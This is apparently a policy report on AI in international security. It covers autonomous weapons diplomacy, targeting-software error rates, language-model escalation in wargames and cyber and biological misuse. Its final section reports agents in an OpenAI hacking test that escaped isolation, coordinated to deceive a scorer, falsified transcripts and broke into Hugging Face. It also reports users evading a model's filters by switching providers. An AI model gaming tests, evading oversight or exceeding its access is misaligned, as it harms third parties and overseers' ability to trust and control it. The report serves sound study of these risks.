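The majority voting for resolutions on autonomous weapons hardly changed as the resolutions' requests grew stronger. The first resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The second set up a new UN forum for discussion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The third called on the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations", as the United Nations'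 *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records. The fourth urged states to negotiate.

The United States supported the first resolution and opposed the third and fourth. India opposed the first but not the third or fourth. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, still counted India among the "key opponents" of negotiations, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China's position was deliberately ambiguous, favouring a binding instrument once conditions have matured.

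A vote for a recommendation commits a government to very little, so the number of states willing to open negotiations is a better measure of support. That number rose quickly. In September 2025, Brazil told the CCW group on behalf of 42 states that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members, but the group works by consensus, so a majority is not enough to open negotiations.

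### What the Review Conference decided

The parties met again from 16 November 2026 for the convention's five-yearly Review Conference. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year, while the United States offered a five-year process to draft non-binding guidelines.

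On the first day, Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state backed the demand, but one objection was enough to stop the meeting. Excélsior had linked Russia's procedural campaign before the conference to its wish to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the event.

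The compromise gives the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules, which Nakamitsu called very unfortunate (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026).

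The group now has to develop an instrument, a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which only required it to list what one might contain. The deadline is closer to what the ICRC wanted than to the American proposal. But the United States and Russia made no concessions on binding law, and either can block consensus in 2028.

The existing law of war applies to AI weapons as it does to any weapon, so KPBS went too far in concluding that they will remain "unregulated" for at least two more years. Hinds made the same point in the KPBS report when she said that the commander remains responsible for using force lawfully. States lack a rule on how much a weapon may do alone before the commander is responsible in name only.

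### Are these weapons already in use?

Reports disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. AFP's article in Citizen Digital states that countries already use weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention. IBTimes UK cites experts who told the German news agency DPA that there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Activists told WAMC that armed drones have struck independently in a few cases, but that nobody has deployed such drones widely.

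Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definition. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles have had a fully automatic mode since the 1980s, but few people mean those when they talk about killer robots. The best-known disputed case is in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which it described as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone in that mode. Outside observers would find it hard to tell which mode was used, since the wreckage looks much the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

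Drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures reported by KPBS. This is weak evidence about autonomy, since people still controlled the drones remotely, but it does show how quickly a cheap weapon can spread through a civil war. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, is concerned about this kind of spread. She notes that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons, which they could never do with nuclear weapons.

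### From sensor data to an officer's approval

Decision-support systems fall outside the CCW's characterisation because a person approves each attack. How much protection this approval gives depends on what the person knows when giving it. Armies have used such software since the 1970s, when programmers wrote its rules by hand. Today's versions learn patterns from data. Wood and colleagues place them in a common military model of decision-making, in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The software processes intelligence in the first two stages and can rank the options in the third.

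Suppose a fighter gave his old phone to a cousin last month. An intelligence service has the number on file and still tracks its location, so the data are out of date before any software processes them. Meanwhile, drones film the cousin's street. One program labels the objects in the video as trucks, weapons or people, and others process messages and intercepted calls. Each can mislabel something, especially in conditions unlike those in its training data. For example, the video program may label a shovel on a man's shoulder as a rifle.

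The system then combines these observations into a record of one person. If it attributes the phone, the visits to a fighter's house and the supposed rifle to the cousin, three weak pieces of evidence look like a strong case. The system compares the record with those of known fighters and produces a score. Someone sets the score above which a name goes on the list, and a commander who wants more targets can lower that threshold even when the evidence has not changed.

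The officer receives a final summary, typically a name, a location and an estimate of the number of civilians nearby. If a language model wrote the summary, it may also have left out a doubt expressed in the source or added an unsupported detail. The officer can check the file for consistency but may be unable to learn that the phone changed hands. After the strike, an analyst may see that the tracked phone has gone silent, count a fighter killed, and so enter the mistake back into the database as a success.

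### How a 95 per cent accurate system can be wrong 98 times in 100

Even when the data contain no mistakes, most of the people the software flags for the officer can be non-combatants, because combatants are a small share of a large population. In an illustrative city of 1,000,000 people, 1,000 are combatants. The software has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of the combatants, or 950 people. Its specificity is also 95 per cent, meaning that it correctly passes over 95 per cent of everyone else. It wrongly flags the remaining 5 per cent, or 49,950 people.

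It flags 950 of the 1,000 combatants and misses 50. It also flags 5 per cent of the 999,000 other people, which is 49,950. The officer therefore receives 50,900 names, of which 950 are right, or just under 1.9 per cent. In general, the share of correct flags is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of combatants in the population. When *p* is very small, false flags swamp correct ones unless *c* is extremely close to 1.

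| Case | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 combatants in 1,000,000; 95% sensitivity and specificity | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Same city, specificity raised to 99.9% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Same city, a second and independent 95% check | about 903 | about 2,498 | 26.5% |
| 1,000 combatants in 10,000; 95% sensitivity and specificity | 950 | 450 | 67.9% |

The last case shows why the same program can be useful at a front line and disastrous in a city. The third case assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. An officer who looks at the same phone records is not an independent check, so the true share would be lower.

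Reviewing the 50,900 names would take one officer about 283 hours at twenty seconds a name, or 25,450 hours at half an hour each. A competent army would narrow the search first, for instance to people seen at a military site. The example shows that a government which reports "95 per cent accuracy" has said very little about how many of its targets are the right people. It does not estimate how any real system performs.

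### Use in recent wars

The most detailed public account of such a system is *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), for which Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that an internal check of a sample had found about one in ten wrongly marked, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and called the software a database for cross-checking intelligence.

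If the officers' account is right, their "90 per cent" is the share of flagged people who were correctly identified, which is a different measure from the 95 per cent in the example. The wrongly flagged tenth of the list would be some 3,700 people. To make so few errors in a population of over two million, the software would have had to avoid flagging about 99.8 per cent of non-militants. That is difficult, but counting more people as militants would make it easier to achieve on paper. Some of Abraham's sources complained that the definition of a militant was loose.

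American use is better documented, but in less detail. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg that machine-learning tools had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting programme, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old and recognition software has since improved, but armies seldom publish newer ones. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found that some twenty people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 in the Iraq war. Commanders want the software because it needs so few people, but this also means that far fewer people look at each target.

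The American military now uses general-purpose models as well as specialised ones. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, had suggested and ranked targets during the American campaign against Iran. A month earlier, Amodei had written that the Pentagon used Claude widely for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and that frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Even so, such models are moving closer to the control of weapons. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's technology would turn spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms in a Pentagon competition, though it would not choose targets.

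### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event more often than students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it even though their instruments contradicted it.

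The best-known military case was in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado during the Iraq war, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile. British investigators found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and the crew that fired had about a minute to decide.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a larger experiment with more mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the results do not show how intelligence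 officers behave on duty. They suggest, however, that a short training course could increase overreliance on AI.

Deference can also be sensible. Wood and colleagues cite a philosophical defence of deferring to such systems under certain conditions. If the software is more accurate than the officer, an officer who overrules it on instinct will make more mistakes. Officers improve decisions when they have information the software lacks and enough time to use it, but a rule that only requires "a human in the loop" does not guarantee either condition.

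### The forums for military AI beyond weapons

Two processes cover decision support, and neither has produced binding rules. The Assembly's resolution on AI in the military domain was first introduced in 2024, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It led in 2025 to a decision to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states would discuss opportunities, challenges and proposals for norms. The text contained no measures for states to adopt.

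The REAIM summits have lost support as their texts became more specific. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a declaration of principles, and neither the United States nor China signed. Changes of government and disputes between allies may also explain some of the decline.

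### Nuclear command

Nuclear command is a chain that runs from satellites and radars, through the officers who assess a warning, to the leader who decides and the network that carries the order. AI could be used at any point in this chain. A program that schedules maintenance on a radio link carries very different risks from one that a president relies on to know whether missiles are on their way.

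The problem of false alarms is most severe in nuclear early warning. No state has suffered a nuclear attack since early-warning systems came into service, so every alarm of one has been false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. An automated adviser would need some equivalent of that judgement, but it could be trained only on simulated attacks.

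In December 2025 the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France voted against. The American, British and French governments had already pledged, in a 2022 joint paper for a nuclear treaty conference, to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. These three therefore probably objected to something other than human control, perhaps the text's coverage of whole communications systems or its reference to eliminating the weapons.

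China and the United States reached a much shorter understanding in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding covers only that decision, not the warnings and advice that reach the leader beforehand, and it has no means of verification. Its advantage is that both governments could agree to it, whereas one of them later rejected the Assembly's wider version.

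### What language models did in wargames

No government has proposed letting a language model decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. Officers may still ask one to summarise a crisis or suggest options, and researchers have begun to test what kind of advice it would give.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which five language models from 2023 governed imaginary countries. In each game, copies of one model played eight countries for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The games began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The most violent model was a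 version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, and an army would be unlikely to use it. The models are long obsolete, and the experiment had no human players for comparison.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China. AI models given the same scenario agreed with the experts on much of the overall approach, but they could be more aggressive in particular decisions. This difference seems important because one decision in a crisis may be enough to start a war.

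Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

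The striking 95 per cent figure is a share of games, and a game of a dozen or more turns offers many chances to cross the nuclear threshold once. Payne also designed the crises to be severe, and the models may have treated them as fiction. The study ran only 21 games across three models and several scenarios, so it provides little evidence about any particular model.

His result on deadlines may be more useful to a defence ministry. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a known final turn. A ministry that tested the model only without time limits would not see this aggression until it used the model in a crisis with a deadline.

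### Decisions still open

The CCW group has until 2028 to settle the legal form of its instrument, but some substantive questions would matter even if the text stayed voluntary. States have to decide whether to ban weapons that target people, or only those whose effects a commander cannot foresee. They also have to decide whether approving a mission counts as control over each attack within it. If they leave these questions to national interpretation, as Türkiye's statement suggests some would prefer, two armies could follow the same text and behave differently.

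States have not yet agreed which body should make decisions about targeting software. A useful first question would be whether armies must measure what share of the software's flags are correct, in the place where they use it, before they act on its target lists. Another is whether an officer must have a minimum amount of time and an independent source of information to check each target. Armies will resist publishing their accuracy figures, with some reason, because an enemy could use them to learn how to hide. They could still adopt a common method of measurement and keep the results secret.

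Nuclear-armed governments would have to choose which stages of nuclear command to cover. The launch decision is the easiest, since several have already promised to keep it under human control. Warning and advice are harder, and a general-purpose model would most likely be introduced there, perhaps only to summarize long reports for officers. A rule on "AI in launch decisions" would not apply to that tool, and an approval process for weapons would probably never examine it.

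## Cyber and biological misuse of general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can threaten international security even if no army uses it, because an attacker can open an account and ask for help. A hacker may use one to break into a foreign ministry, or a laboratory to work on a more dangerous virus. In both cases a person directs the model towards harm, whereas nobody ordered the July attack on Hugging Face.

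A choice between narrow AI and AGI leaves out general-purpose models. People already misuse these models, so a security body could take up the problem now.

### What a model adds to an attack

An attacker needs expertise and labour, and a model can supply some of either or both. Researchers call this gain "uplift" and measure it against what the attacker could do with other tools, so a model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who can get the textbook.

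The main thing novices lack is expertise. A state's intelligence service or weapons laboratory already employs experts, so it may gain more from a model's labour, for instance when the model sorts thousands of stolen emails overnight. Because there are so many novices, even a small rise in each one's chance of success could matter. A capable state poses a different danger because it starts much closer to a working weapon and needs less help to finish it.

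A model's refusals also affect novices and states differently. They may well stop a student who asks how to make a pathogen. A state virologist can give medical reasons for asking about the same organism, and those reasons may be genuine.

### Simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

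A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview improved but kept the same product name, so a government that tested only the first version would have missed the improvement.

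The simulations were easier than many real attacks. AISI told the models to attack, gave them access to a network with no active defenders, and did not penalize them for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. Many hospitals and local councils probably run such networks.

AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates are rough, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI cannot tell from them at what length it would begin to fail.

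Some observers thought the claims about Mythos were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the disagreement to there being two versions of the model. The earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5. The later one was much better at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), but many of the tests in use were too easy to show the difference.

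In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* made a stronger claim, naming GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 edition of that framework reserves this level for models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", one level down, seven months earlier. The designation is OpenAI's own assessment and may also work as advertising. But it has a drawback for the company, because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and only a small group of testers can use the full capability.

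### Attacks on real targets

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of decisions in each campaign. Claude's output overstated its findings and sometimes contained made-up login details, so the attackers had to check it. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to confirm the account.

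Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to state services, criminal groups and lone individuals. One espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another operation, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

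Anthropic argues that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and individuals. The cases fit that view, but the company selected them as the most notable it had found, and nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without Claude. They are also a small part of the total, since Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In the cyber cases, the attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Mythos class that did best in AISI's simulations, so restricting only the most powerful models would not have prevented these attacks.

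### The novice trial in biology

The best experiment on biological uplift tested whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

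The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within the range of chance. On the easiest of the three, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was significant. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

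Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models often gave wrong technical details, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better.

The result is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but less so than the headline figures suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A very large benefit therefore seems unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

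The trial also left out several obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Beginners did much better when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments gained substantially from AI in sessions of up to 13 hours, and beat experts on several tests. The models often did even better working alone. The two studies suggest that in 2025 a novice's main obstacle was laboratory work, including manual skill, more than access to knowledge. A test with only written questions would not measure that obstacle.

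### What developers have reported since

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. Anthropic has since become more worried about its models helping experts. In its June 2026 system card, or safety-test report, for Claude Mythos 5, it treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

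Anthropic judged that a weaker model, Sonnet 5, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, and was unsure how much the model might speed up the work of experts. None of this contradicts the findings of Hong and colleagues, who tested older models and did not study experts.

Anthropic makes these judgements about products it wants to sell. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of its decision on the later Mythos 5.1, urges the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026.

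In September 2026 Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that might serve a weapons programme, some of it with state support. In one case, researchers wanted help with a grant application for work at a military institute that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude's filters blocked the requests. In another, a bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models for weeks and received what the company considered mainly clerical help. In a third, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the filters allowed the work.

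Outside experts disagreed with Anthropic about how much to infer from the cases. Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed the findings, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. The cases are good evidence that scientists with state links want these models enough to evade the company's blocks, but weak evidence that any weapons programme has advanced.

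### The law that already applies

Three existing sets of rules cover much of this conduct without mentioning AI.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | What it asks | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Member states | Never develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons | No inspectors; a member can complain to the Security Council |
| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) | All states, about non-state actors | Outlaw work by such actors on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and control related materials | A Council committee examines national reports |
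| UN norms for cyberspace (2015) | All states | Do not damage other states' critical infrastructure or knowingly let wrongful cyber acts come from one's territory | Nobody, since the norms are voluntary |

The Biological Weapons Convention binds virtually every country, as Fluegel (2025) notes in an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. A government that develops a biological weapon with Claude breaks the Convention just as it would if its scientists worked unaided. But whether the work is illegal depends on its purpose, which Anthropic could not establish even with access to some of the researchers' conversations.

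Resolution 1540 deals with terrorists and other non-state actors. The Security Council adopted it unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every member, including those that never negotiated it. It requires states to pass and enforce criminal laws and to control exports and "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could help in designing a weapon. A government could arguably bring an AI model within the resolution by putting it on such a list.

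Cyberspace has weaker rules. The General Assembly endorsed eleven voluntary norms in 2015, and in 2025 states agreed to set up a permanent UN forum to discuss them. The norms apply whether a person or a model does the hacking, but they do not forbid espionage itself. The campaigns that Anthropic attributed to groups linked to China and Russia may therefore have broken the victims' national laws without clearly breaking an international rule. The norms also do not specifically address a company whose model carries out most of a hacking operation for someone in another country.

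### What a ban on AI for biological weapons would add

Members of the Convention are already bound by the ban that Amodei proposed to the Security Council. Agreeing to it again would do little to restrain a government willing to break the Convention in secret.

An agreement would add more if it placed duties on the companies that develop models. After Claude's filters blocked the chikungunya requests, the operator of the platform the researchers used routed similar requests to a competitor's more permissive model. A user refused by one company can turn to another. A common minimum standard would make that harder, which is probably the best reason for an international agreement on misuse.

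Resolution 1540 is a useful precedent for such a duty. The Council could require every state to make its developers test models for dangerous biological capabilities and restrict access where necessary, but leave each state to write its own law. This might suit Washington better than a new agency, because the United States proposed resolution 1540 and Kratsios wants each country to make its own AI laws. But he also opposes global governance of AI, and he might see a binding resolution as a form of it.

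Resolution 1540 has two other weaknesses as a precedent. In 2004 several governments objected that the Security Council's fifteen members were making law for every country, and countries without a frontier developer could raise the same objection again. The resolution also concerns non-state actors, whereas several of Anthropic's biological cases involved state-backed research. A new resolution would have to cover what a developer provides to any customer, including a government laboratory.

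Verifying compliance with new rules would be harder than drafting them. Negotiations on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022, Russia used the Convention's complaint procedure to seek an investigation of American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it. The 1540 committee reviews what governments submit and does not inspect laboratories.

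President Trump proposed another approach in September 2025, when he promised to verify compliance with the Convention using an AI system that "everyone can trust". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) welcomed the idea, and Fluegel advised governments to use the political opening rather than dwell on the details. Such software could compare publications, purchases and satellite images and suggest where to look. But weapons laboratories are so rare that most of its alarms would probably be false, and people would still have to visit the laboratories.

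AI companies can see some conduct that inspectors cannot. In one 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it struggled to act on its findings, since the operator it banned over the chikungunya case returned within days. Governments would also hesitate to let a foreign company decide which of their scientists looked suspicious.

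Testing the models themselves is more practical. A national institute such as AISI could check whether a model gives dangerous help and whether its safeguards hold, without needing to know users' intentions. In June, before asking the Council for common testing standards, Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests and for government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks, as described in Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Those requirements would apply to Anthropic and its competitors, while a ban on use alone would apply mainly to their customers.

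Restricting the most capable biological models to trusted researchers, as both Weber and Anthropic recommend, would cause a dispute over who counts as trusted. The Convention gives its members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and developing countries have long insisted on it. A virologist working on a vaccine in Nairobi or Dhaka would have a fair complaint if an American company granted access only to laboratories in allied countries. States would have to agree on criteria for access and on an appeals process for researchers a company turns away.

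They would also have to decide what to do about models that anyone can download. The developer cannot see how people use such a model or cut off someone who misuses it, and users can often remove its safeguards. A test before publication might therefore be the last chance to restrict it.

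## AI agents that act outside their instructions

During 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Until then, loss of control had mostly been a forecast, and diplomats could put off discussing it for lack of an example. By September there were several examples, one involving a government database, and the Security Council met to discuss the problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

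In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model finds and exploits security flaws. Each agent receives a piece of vulnerable software and must retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it broke in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test in an isolated environment and without the filters that limit hacking by its public products, to measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model both took part in what followed, though the research model did most of it.

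In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The test's designers did not know these tasks were impossible. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

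OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to deceive this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gave the group information.

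About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this work. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They also broke into one other outside service and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face's timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days.

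### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers to the test, but needed a way to make them look as if they had been obtained legitimately. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), had instead described the agents searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers.

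The agents also worked on altering their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway. None of this suggests that they aimed to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

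The finding about motive is less certain than the account of what the agents did. "Motive" here means the purpose given in the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which does not always match what drives its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week in July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

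### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for each other and reach the internet without permission; an internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
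| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, and shuts the system down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get out again through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
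| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Australia, Anthropic and the British tests

The best-documented case was not clearly international, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, but the Medicare case in Australia was. The Center on International Cooperation reports that an OpenAI agent reached files in a government database of health statistics in June, and the public learned of it about three months later. Much less is known about the Medicare case, since nobody seems to have published an outside investigation of it.

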